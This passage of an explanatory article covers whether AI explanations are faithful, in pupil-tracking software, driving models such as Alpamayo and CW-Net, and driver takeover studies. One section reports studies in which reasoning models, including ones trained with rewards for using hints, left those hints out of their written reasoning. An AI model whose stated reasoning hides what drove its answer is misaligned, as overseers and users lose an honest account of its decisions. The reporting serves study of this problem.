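- **Learning rate:** the probability that a pupil who has not mastered it does so after one more practice question.

Suppose prior mastery is 0.40, slip is 0.10 and guess is 0.20, and the pupil answers correctly. There is a 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 probability that she has mastered the skill and gets the answer right. There is a 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 probability that she has not mastered it and guesses correctly. The updated estimate is the first number as a share of the total:

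$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.12}=\frac{0.36}{0.48}=0.75$$

The program then adjusts for learning. With a learning rate of 0.10, it adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25 to the mastery estimate, giving 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775.

Suppose the program had put the mastery of the girl who mistyped two fractions at 0.95, a common threshold for moving a pupil on. Under the same rule, with the same slip, guess and learning rates, her first wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.73 and her second to 0.33. Her teacher could see those figures and object that a slip rate of 0.10 is too low for a child typing fractions on a tablet. If it were 0.20, the same two answers would leave her at 0.62. The teacher could also question whether a problem tests the skill it is labelled with, or whether a guess rate of 0.20 makes sense for a question with only two options.

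The four numbers are less reliable than they seem, because software usually estimates them from pupils' answers. Beck and Chang (2007) showed that quite different sets of numbers can predict the same answers while implying different levels of mastery. The basic method also assumes that pupils never forget a skill, and it treats each skill separately, so progress with fractions has no effect on the estimate for decimals. But a teacher can identify these assumptions and dispute them.

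Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four numbers with a neural network. After each answer, the network updates a list of internal numbers (128 in the version Padi and colleagues built) and uses it to predict whether the pupil will answer the next question correctly. A teacher can see that the prediction fell after two mistakes, but she can't find the slip rate because no single number in the list represents it.

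A school might accept this if deep models were much more accurate, but Padi and colleagues found little sign of that. They compared models on two collections of pupils' answers from ASSISTments, an online maths platform. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the larger collection, a deep model scored 0.700. A model built from decision trees scored 0.697 with the same kind of information, and 0.777 when it also had data such as response times and problem difficulty.

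Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.756 with that extra information, while the deep model improved only to 0.708. Padi and colleagues did not tune the deep models and fed the extra information in through a simple mechanism, so better versions might do well. They also did not test Bayesian knowledge tracing. Still, the logistic regression result matters for the choice between accuracy and interpretability because a person can read that model's weights directly.

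### Do explanations of pupils' results hold up?

Where a school does use an opaque model, the explanation can depend heavily on the method used to produce it. Swamy and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, trained neural networks to predict which students would succeed in five large online courses, then applied five explanation methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, to the same models and students. The families of methods disagreed about which features were important, and the choice of method affected the explanation more than the choice of course did.

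At least some of those explanations must therefore be poor guides to what the model relied on, although we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The methods also explain somewhat different things. Some divide credit for a prediction among a student's features, while others look for a change that would have altered the prediction. A student who got advice from one method to watch more lectures and from another to start quizzes earlier would have no way of knowing about this difference.

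Padi and colleagues tested a single method more thoroughly. They described each answer with 13 features, trained decision-tree models to predict whether it would be correct, and ranked the features by their average Shapley values. To check whether the rankings were stable, they repeated the work with different random selections of pupils and with both ways of handling missing features. The rankings barely changed, with average correlations between them of 0.989 to 1.000, where 1 means an identical order. The difficulty of the problem ranked first in both collections, followed by the pupil's earlier accuracy on the same skill.

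A ranking can be stable and still wrong, so they also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked features, retraining the model and measuring how much its AUC fell. For comparison, they removed the same number of features at random.

| Features removed | 2012 data: highest-ranked | 2012 data: random | 2009 data: highest-ranked | 2009 data: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
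| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing the highest-ranked features always hurt performance more, so the ranking contains information about what helps the model predict. But two simpler rankings did about as well as the Shapley ranking. On the 2012 data, seven removals guided by one of them reduced the AUC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for the Shapley ranking. The test is also somewhat indirect, because a retrained model may make up for a missing feature by relying on a related one that the original model hardly used.

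The study also shows how a faulty dataset can produce a convincing explanation. The original 2009 file repeated an answer once for every skill attached to the problem, so the model could find the answer it was supposed to predict among the pupil's "earlier" answers. Recent accuracy looked like by far the most important feature. After the researchers removed the duplicates, its average Shapley value fell from 1.384 to 0.213, and it dropped from first place to fifth. They withdrew an earlier conclusion that the most important features differed sharply between the two datasets. The original explanation may have been faithful to the model, but the model had learned from the duplicated answers.

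All these tests measure average importance across thousands of answers. A parent or teacher needs an explanation of the prediction for one pupil, and Padi and colleagues did not test whether such explanations are stable or faithful. They give three examples, including a pupil whose predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.108, explained mostly by her poor earlier accuracy. They describe such interpretations as hypotheses about the model and call testing them the most important unfinished work.

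### Written reasons for driving

A sentence such as "slowing because a pedestrian is crossing" is easier to understand than a heat map or a list of scores. To train models to produce such sentences, researchers need many examples of driving with reasons attached. For the BDD-X dataset, released in 2018, Kim and colleagues had online workers watch dashcam videos and write down what the driver was doing and why. According to *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the dataset has 26,228 annotations over about 77 hours of driving.

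The workers who wrote the explanations could not ask the drivers for their reasons, so they made informed guesses. Kim and colleagues knew that a model trained on these guesses might produce rationalisations. They trained one network to drive and another to write the explanations, and encouraged the second to attend to the same parts of the image as the first. This ties the text to the driving network's attention, but the text does not affect the driving.

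Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues tried to get better reasons by asking drivers. Thirty-five experienced drivers each drove around Brisbane for about 40 minutes and explained their actions, either in the car or afterwards while watching a replay. Their explanations covered 2,050 events. Such data can help a model explain driving as people do, but it can't ensure that its explanations will be faithful. A model that learns from a driver's reason for slowing down may itself slow down for a different reason.

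Newer models write the reason before they plan the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in which a language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short account of what the car should do and why. A second component then generates a path for about the next six seconds.

Observers watching video wrote all the reasons NVIDIA used for training. Human annotators first watched two seconds of video and marked anything that might influence the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, identified the driving decision, and wrote a reason using only causes they had already marked. This prevented them from explaining a manoeuvre by something that happened after it. Language models such as GPT-5 followed a similar procedure to label videos on a much larger scale, and the full dataset has 700,000 video segments.

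*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate such examples can state one thing and do another. NVIDIA therefore added a training stage that rewarded agreement between the reason and the path. Software converted each path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracted the intended action from the written reason. The model earned 1 point if the two matched in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. According to the paper, this training improved consistency by 37%. In difficult situations, the model's planned paths were also up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that produced no reasons.

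These are useful improvements, but the consistency score depends only on what the car does, not why. If the text is "slow down for the cyclist" and the car slows down, the model earns the point even if it would have slowed down on an empty road. For a separate reward, another AI model graded the stated causes from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the reference reason. This reward encourages the driving model to give the reason an observer would give.

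The design also allows the car's path to be generated without relying on the stated reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that generates the path has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's motion and the text. Writing the reason first lets it affect the path but doesn't guarantee that it will.

NVIDIA presented explanation as a selling point when it released Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the technology would let cars "explain their driving decisions", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). Car makers are supposed to use the model to train smaller ones rather than run it in the vehicle, so a finding about Alpamayo may not hold for the smaller models. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo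 2 Super for robotaxis* describes a larger successor that also produces written reasons, and a tool that generates reasons for training without human annotators.

### Does the car follow its stated reason?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by changing their written reasons, keeping the camera images the same, and measuring how far the planned path moved. They deleted the reason in one test and rewrote the decision in another, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a path can shift slightly even when only the wording changes, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

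Three of the models ran on the same 349 real driving events. The distances in the table are averaged over the whole path. The last column covers only the unaltered cases in which the model's reason included a direction.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
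| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason moved the path no more than a paraphrase did, which suggests that the images and the car's motion usually give the model enough information to choose a path. But a false reason moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. The average shift at the end of the path was about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between the reason and the path weak. It is weak relative to the effect of the cameras, but a car could hit something by moving that far.

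AutoVLA had the opposite pattern. Its path usually ended on the side its reason named, including in 187 of 202 cases on a second dataset. But it responded more when the text was removed than when its content was changed. The reason and the path probably agreed because the model based both on the same scene, so their agreement is limited evidence of faithfulness. A passenger who compared AutoVLA's reasons with its turns would find that they usually matched, but would learn little about whether the reasons had caused the turns.

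The low agreement for the Alpamayo models calls for some caution. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so they could count a truthful reason as false if, for example, a car nudged left around a parked van while the road bent right. That may explain part of the gap, since Alpamayo's left and right paths ended in almost the same place, while AutoVLA's ended about seven metres apart. The results also don't directly contradict NVIDIA's 37% improvement, because NVIDIA used a different measure and the version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested lacked the extra training. Alpamayo-1.5 did have that training, but its stated direction still predicted almost nothing about where its path ended.

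In another experiment, the researchers edited the video to remove an object the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and reran the model. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reason, so a model can describe the road accurately and still give a wrong account of its own driving.

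Earlier work had similar results. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. They suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of training. The newer experiments had more mixed results, because changing the text did affect some paths.

It might be safer for a car to ignore a mistaken reason, such as the text "the road is clear" when the cameras show a child. A developer can reasonably give the images more weight than the text, as long as the company does not present the text as the cause of what the car did.

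### What reasoning models leave out

Tutoring chatbots and AI graders raise the same problem, since many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say it remains unclear whether these models' answers are based on the reasoning they show users.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek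 R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for using hints to wrong answers. The models learned to use the hints almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Other tests give much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary comparison questions, such as whether one place is south of another, and then whether the second is south of the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that something other than the argument decided the answer. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

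The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where an influence they had planted changed the model's answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions across a large set of everyday questions. Written reasoning may therefore be adequate most of the time and still omit an influence in the cases where someone would want to know about it. Manalu and colleagues also cite recent warnings that omitting one influence does not make all of a model's reasoning unfaithful. The models that Chen and Arcuschin studied are now well over a year old, so the rates for current ones could be different.

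Suppose a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot, mentions that the pupil is usually a C student, and asks for a mark. The chatbot gives a C and explains that the topic sentences are weak. That criticism could be accurate even if the teacher's remark determined the mark. She could find out more by starting a new conversation, leaving out the remark and asking for the mark several times.

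## Do explanations help a driver take over in time?

At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so it travels about 56 metres while its driver listens to a two-second message. Suppose a lorry has stopped 90 metres ahead and the car's software has missed it. With hard braking on a dry road (a deceleration of 7 m/s²), the car needs about 55 metres to stop. A driver who takes one second to react will stop with about 7 metres to spare. If she listens to the whole message and then takes one second to react, she will hit the lorry at about 94 km/h.

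A driver who sees a lorry ahead can brake while a spoken explanation is still playing, so the explanation helps only if it makes her notice the lorry earlier or respond better. A loud tone might do that just as well. Explanations could be more useful before an emergency. A driver who learned last week that her car reacts badly to stationary lorries can watch for them and keep a foot near the brake, without having to take in an explanation when a lorry appears.

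### Requested takeovers and silent failures

In some takeovers, the software detects that it is near one of its limits, perhaps because dirt has blocked a camera, and alerts the driver to take control. Giving a reason in the alert can help, since "lane markings missing" tells her where to look first. In a silent failure, the software has not detected its own mistake, so the driver gets no alert. She has to notice the hazard, realise that the car will not respond to it, and act.

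Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Awareness to Intent* that silent failures are probably more common and more dangerous than requested takeovers in Level 2 cars, although most researchers have studied requests. They cite two earlier experiments. Louw and colleagues found that when a lane-keeping system failed silently, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving the car themselves.

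In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from her.

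The operator had been looking at her phone, and the Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators.

No explanation could have helped in the last 0.2 seconds. A display of the changing classifications might have warned an attentive operator several seconds earlier, but this operator was not watching the road and probably would not have been watching a display either. An alarm could have reached her, but if it had sounded whenever the car reclassified an object, operators would have heard many false alarms and might have learned to ignore them. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, she had causal power, because her brake pedal worked throughout, but she lacked epistemic access and, arguably, self-control.

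### How CW-Net works

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is meant to help drivers learn what a self-driving car is likely to get wrong. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026. Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, which develops self-driving taxis, and the other two were at MIT.

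CW-Net is a concept layer of the kind described earlier, fitted into the middle of an existing planner. The planner considers many candidate paths, gives each one a score called a reward, and chooses a path with a high reward. In the original planner, a final layer of the network computes the reward directly from internal numbers that nobody can read. Kenny and colleagues replaced this layer with two new parts. One is a classifier that scores human concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The other is a new reward layer that receives only those scores. The reward for a candidate path τ becomes:

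$$r'=R'\bigl(C(E(h,\tau))\bigr)$$

Here h is the network's summary of the scene, and E combines that summary with the candidate path. C is the concept classifier and R′ is the new reward layer. Because R′ receives only the output of C, two paths can have different rewards only if their concept scores differ.

Here is an invented example of a car that brakes, with two concepts and two paths. Suppose R′ multiplies the "approaching stopped vehicle" score by −10 and the "making progress" score by 4, then adds the results.

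| Candidate path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Making progress" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 0.8 | −5.8 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The car stops because stopping has the higher reward, −1.0. An engineer can check this by lowering the stopped-vehicle score for the first path to 0.1 and changing nothing else. The reward for continuing then rises to 2.2, and the car keeps going. This connects the explanation to the car's action more strongly than in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, where the written reasons are only one of several inputs to the part that generates the path.

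Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions as well as to recognise concepts, because a planner might drive worse if all its information has to pass through a short list of concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which describes the *Nature* version, the training data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, a Motional scientist and one of the paper's senior authors, reports a difference of less than 1% in driving capability between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms.

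### Three tests on a track

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a professional safety driver behind the wheel, while a display showed the active concepts. They deliberately used an earlier, experimental planner that, in Tomov's words, had "notable gaps". This made surprising behaviour easier to find, but the tests therefore provide little evidence of how often a finished product would need explaining.

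In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle based on its past training data, and says the explanation helped the researchers predict the behaviour and eventually fix it.

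The mistaken belief about the cone could have mattered on a public road. A driver who held it would have expected trouble near cones and relaxed elsewhere, but the car might have stopped where there were no cones. However, removing the cone was enough to disprove the belief. CW-Net helped by indicating what to look for next, which is more useful to an engineer than to a driver.

The cyclist test is more relevant to takeovers. The car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concepts on the display indicated that it wasn't. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate, rule-based safety system had braked when the car got too close. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the explanations.

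A driver who had only watched the car stop would have grown more confident with every successful stop, even though the car was relying on its last backup each time. If she later met a cyclist in a situation that the backup handled badly, she might have waited too long to brake. The driver who got the explanation had a reason to distrust the car while it still appeared to be working, and she had time to think about it because nothing was going wrong yet. At 40 km/h, a driver who is ready to brake one second earlier can stop about 11 metres sooner.

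In the third test, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a version of the classifier that ran alongside the original planner and did not replace its reward layer. The explanations were therefore post hoc, so the argument that the concepts must have caused the decision does not apply.

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues also report an online study with 120 people. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with a mistaken belief about why the car had behaved as it did. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. For the *Nature* version, the team ran online studies with driving scenes from Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what a car would do.

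Neither the online studies nor the track tests measured whether drivers with explanations avoid more collisions than drivers without them. Participants in the online studies didn't steer a car, and the track tests recorded only a trained professional's beliefs and level of caution. Beliefs and predictions are still reasonable things to measure, since a driver who expects the wrong thing will probably react late. The preprint also shows that the team dropped a fourth scenario, and a few chosen cases of odd behaviour can't show how often explanations would help or distract drivers in ordinary driving.

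### Do CW-Net's labels mean what they say?

Tomov claims that the explanations are "causally faithful", and contrasts them with written reasons that are easy to understand but may not be accurate. This is largely right for the planner's own choices, because the equation lets information affect them only through the concept scores. But as with any concept layer, a score can depend on things that its label does not describe.

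The preprint reports that the concept classifier had a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Precision is the share of the classifier's detections that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. If a concept with exactly those figures were present in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them and would also report it in about 258 scenes where it was absent.

Low precision is common when a classifier looks for rare things. If the concept occurs in one scene out of a hundred, those 258 false reports come from 9,900 scenes, an error rate of less than 3%. An engineer might be satisfied with that. But the driver's display shows only the reports that the concept is present, and on these figures about three in four of those would be wrong.

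The "approaching stopped vehicle" score may have been high near the cone because the planner's summary of the scene resembled scenes with a stopped vehicle, as Tomov interprets it. But the score might also have responded to something that happened to accompany stopped vehicles in the training data, such as the shape of the kerb. A driver needs to know where the car will stop next, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

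The figures for bicycles are worse. The preprint gives the bicycle concept a precision of 0.00, so practically none of the classifier's reports of a bicycle were correct. This makes it harder to interpret the cyclist test, in which the display suggested that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. The original planner may never have taken cyclists into account, or its internal summary may have contained the cyclist and the added classifier missed it. The difference hardly mattered to the safety driver, because the modified planner was steering the car and would not have avoided the cyclist in either case, but an engineer would need to know which part to repair.

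The cyclist test also contradicts Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. A backup system outside the planner braked for the cyclist, and no concept was involved. CW-Net explains the planner's choice of path, but the driver wants to know why the car stopped. She could only infer the reason from what was missing on the display, and confirming it took further analysis. A more useful display would also show when the backup system has taken over. This wouldn't need a neural network, because the rule that triggered the backup is already written down.

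These problems weaken the claim that explanations are faithful more than the claim that they are useful in practice. The safety driver drew a correct and useful conclusion from an imperfect display. But such conclusions can go out of date. An overnight software update may change how a car treats cyclists, and a driver used to the old behaviour will not know unless someone tells her.

### Silent failures in a driving simulator

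Wang and colleagues tested whether displays help during the failure itself. The 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, owned a car with driver assistance or said they were familiar with it. Each supervised a Level 2 car on an urban route in a motion simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. The car failed six times without issuing a warning. In three of the failures the hazard was in plain view, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three it was hidden at first, for example behind a parked car, and drivers had to anticipate it from the surroundings.

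The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 12, and half of each group drove at night. One group saw only the road, while the other three also saw graphics that appeared to lie on it, as if shown by a head-up display on the windscreen.

| Display | What drivers saw | What a failure looked like |
|---|---|---|
| None | The road only | No sign except the road itself |
| Perception | Coloured boxes and labels around objects the car had detected | No box around the hazard |
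| Plan | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds of travel, with a shaded stopping area | The line ran into the hazard |
| Combined | Boxes and green line together | A missing box, a line into the hazard, or both |

The simulator registered a takeover when a driver steered by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%. Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of the 218 failures analyzed. On average, they acted about 1.1 seconds before the car would have hit something. The hazards, or the clues to them, had been visible for at least 8 seconds, so drivers acted only near the end of the time available.

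The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and visibility had much larger effects. The odds of a takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis, and drivers acted 0.6 seconds later. They acted about one second earlier when the hazard was in plain view. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with only 12 participants, they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

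The displays did affect how drivers answered the questionnaires they filled in after each event, which covered situation awareness, trust in the car and how safe they felt. On awareness, where the average score was 5.2 and the highest was 7, drivers with the perception display scored 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display. Drivers with the plan display did not differ significantly from the no-display group on awareness, but their trust was 15.5 points higher, on a scale where the average was about 46. The combined display raised trust the most, by 20.8 points, but drivers who saw it scored 0.45 points lower on awareness than those who saw only the perception display.

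Drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues therefore used path analysis, a statistical method, to separate each display's direct effect on takeovers from its indirect effect through awareness. All three displays were associated with higher awareness and, through it, with more takeovers. This estimated indirect effect was largest for the perception display and smallest for the combined one. Only the perception display had a clear indirect effect on how early drivers acted.

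This evidence is weaker than it looks because drivers rated their awareness after each event was over. A driver who had just caught a failure would naturally feel she had understood the situation, while one who had just watched the car hit a pedestrian would not. Success might therefore have raised the awareness scores, whereas the analysis assumes that awareness led to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. A stronger test would pause the simulator before the hazard becomes critical and ask drivers what is around them and what the car is about to do. The paper is also inconsistent about driving at night. Its statistical results show lower awareness after dark, but the discussion refers to higher awareness and bases a theory of night-time vigilance on it.

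"Success" was also defined generously. Once a driver touched the controls firmly enough, the simulator skipped the rest of the event and counted the hazard as avoided. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h with 1.1 seconds left, the hazard would be about 15 metres away, and the car would need about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. An average driver might just have stopped in time if she braked hard at once, and anyone slower would have had to steer around the hazard or hit it.

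All the participants had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more in one session. An ordinary driver may go months without one and will have stopped expecting it. The displays might help her more than they helped these alert volunteers, because she has more to gain, or less, because she may no longer be looking at them.

### When a display looks right and the car is wrong

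The display was the most important artificial feature of the experiment. The researchers recorded the drives in advance and drew the graphics on top, so they could ensure that each failure appeared as a missing box or a line through the hazard. During normal driving the boxes were present and the line avoided obstacles, so a missing box was a reliable sign of danger.

A missing box would be a less dependable warning in a real car. Detection software misses many objects that don't matter, such as a bin on the far pavement, and its boxes can flicker on and off. A driver would have to work out which missing boxes were dangerous while also watching the road. If she braked for all of them, she would often brake needlessly, as a car does in phantom braking.

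The CW-Net cyclist test suggests that showing drivers what the car detects can also mislead them. According to Tomov, the car as a whole detected the cyclist correctly, but the experimental planner did not base its decisions on that detection. A perception display could have drawn an accurate box around the cyclist while the planner was choosing a path into him. The driver would have taken the box as a sign that the car would respond.

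Drivers in the simulator reported lower awareness with the combined display than with the boxes alone, even though the combined display could in principle solve this problem by showing a box around the cyclist and a green line running through it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra graphics may have overloaded them. Perhaps a display could highlight only the objects that the planned path would hit. But if software could reliably detect those conflicts, the car could brake by itself, and the failure would no longer be silent. A display is most valuable when the driver notices something that every part of the software has missed.

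It is also worrying that the plan display raised trust in an experiment full of silent failures, because a driver who trusts the car more may check it less. Drivers may have trusted the car more because they could see where it was going and knew they would have some warning, but they may also have found the display's smooth green line reassuring. The questionnaires can't separate these possibilities. To show that a display produces calibrated trust, researchers would need to find that trust rises where the car drives well and falls where it drives badly.

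### What should a message contain?

In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages on drivers in a simulator with an automatic braking system. Some drivers heard how the car was acting ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience.

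The difference likely arises because a driver can already feel the car braking, while "obstacle ahead" gives her information she may not have and directs her eyes to the road. The benefit depends on the message being true. If the car has braked for a shadow, the message makes her search for something that isn't there, and she may be slower to accelerate to avoid being hit from behind.

In 2023 Kim and colleagues moved this kind of research onto real roads, where they showed passengers mixed-reality graphics of what the vehicle perceived. The graphics did not explain why the vehicle acted, but they improved passengers' reported trust, sense of safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Wang and colleagues also found that showing what the vehicle perceived improved awareness, but in their study trust rose significantly only when the display included the plan. Passengers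 in a car that is working properly have time to look at the graphics out of interest, whereas drivers in a failing car have about a second.

The evidence from these experiments is stronger for information that directs drivers' attention outside the car, such as the location of an obstacle or the objects the car has detected, than for detailed accounts of the car's reasoning. The experiments also show that drivers' preferences are a poor guide to design. Koo's participants drove most safely with a pairing they disliked, and Wang's participants gave the combined display the highest trust scores but did worse on awareness when using it.

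### When should the car speak?

Speech leaves a driver's eyes free, but it still takes attention, and people may stop listening to a car that comments on every event. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car should sometimes delay its messages or say nothing. The 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car, either watching the road or using a phone. None could take over, so the results apply to drivers only indirectly.

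Every participant heard two versions of the car's voice. One announced all six events as soon as they happened. The other, selective version announced some immediately, announced others after 20 seconds and didn't mention the rest, as the researchers had decided in advance. After each event, participants rated the voice from 1 to 7.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Interruption: always speaks / selective | Usefulness: always speaks / selective |
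|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone, with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone, with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Phone, continuous | Delayed | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
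| Mild slowdown | Phone, continuous | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Across all the events, the selective version cut the average interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14. Average trust hardly changed (4.95 for the version that always spoke and 4.96 for the selective one), but usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71 because of the events that the selective version did not mention. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones and much less annoying, which is a good reason to delay a message about a late arrival. But a delay does not help a driver who has to brake, since a car at 100 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in 20 seconds.

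The pedestrian crossing is the most relevant event for driving. Participants were watching the road and could see both the pedestrian and the car yielding, so a message added almost nothing to what they knew about the scene. They still rated the message far more useful than silence. One possible reason is that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event", as one participant said. Another was unsure whether the car had noticed the event for the right reason. Others were happy not to be told about things they could see through the windscreen.

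People who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective version more. Participants' initial trust had a correlation of 0.79 with how much more appropriate they found that version, where 1 is the maximum. If a manufacturer let owners choose how much the car speaks, the people who trust it most would therefore probably hear the fewest messages. In a car that needs a supervising driver, those people may most need reminders to check on it.

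Hamid and colleagues tested only correct messages about events that the car had detected. If a car announces only some of what it detects, a supervising driver can't tell from its silence whether it detected a pedestrian but left her out as too obvious to mention, or failed to detect her at all. If the car announced every pedestrian it detected, a missing announcement would be informative, just as a missing box is on Wang's display, but few drivers would tolerate so many announcements in a city for long. And a driver who notices that an announcement is missing must already have seen the pedestrian, so the driver should be braking.

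## Who can intervene when a car has no driver?

A robotaxi passenger can change the destination, ask the car to pull over or call a support agent, but can't steer or brake. Waymo bars riders from the driver's seat, and the robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals. The car decides when and where it is safe to pull over, so a passenger in the fast lane of a motorway may have to wait.

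Support staff can do a little more. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Tesla's staff can talk to a rider over an audio link, unlock the doors and change the route.

An on-screen explanation can help a passenger decide whether to use the controls she has, though it can't help her avoid a crash. If the car has been stopped for three minutes and the screen shows that a fire engine is blocking the road, she can wait. If the screen gives no reason, she might call support or get out. A message can also reassure her that the car has noticed something, as some passengers in the *When2Talk* experiment suggested. But a false message could do harm. If the screen gives traffic as the reason for the stop while the car is blocking an ambulance, she may not call anyone.

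Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the insurance institute's crash study had no passengers, and the pedestrians and cyclists around a car have no controls. When the car is empty, a remote assistant is usually the only person who can change what it does in the next minute.

### How remote assistance works

The seven companies use different names for the job, but the letters describe much the same process:

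1. The car meets a scene that it can't interpret with confidence, such as unusual traffic controls at a busy drop-off point. It may stop, or continue cautiously.
2. It sends sensor data to an assistance centre, with a question or a proposed plan.
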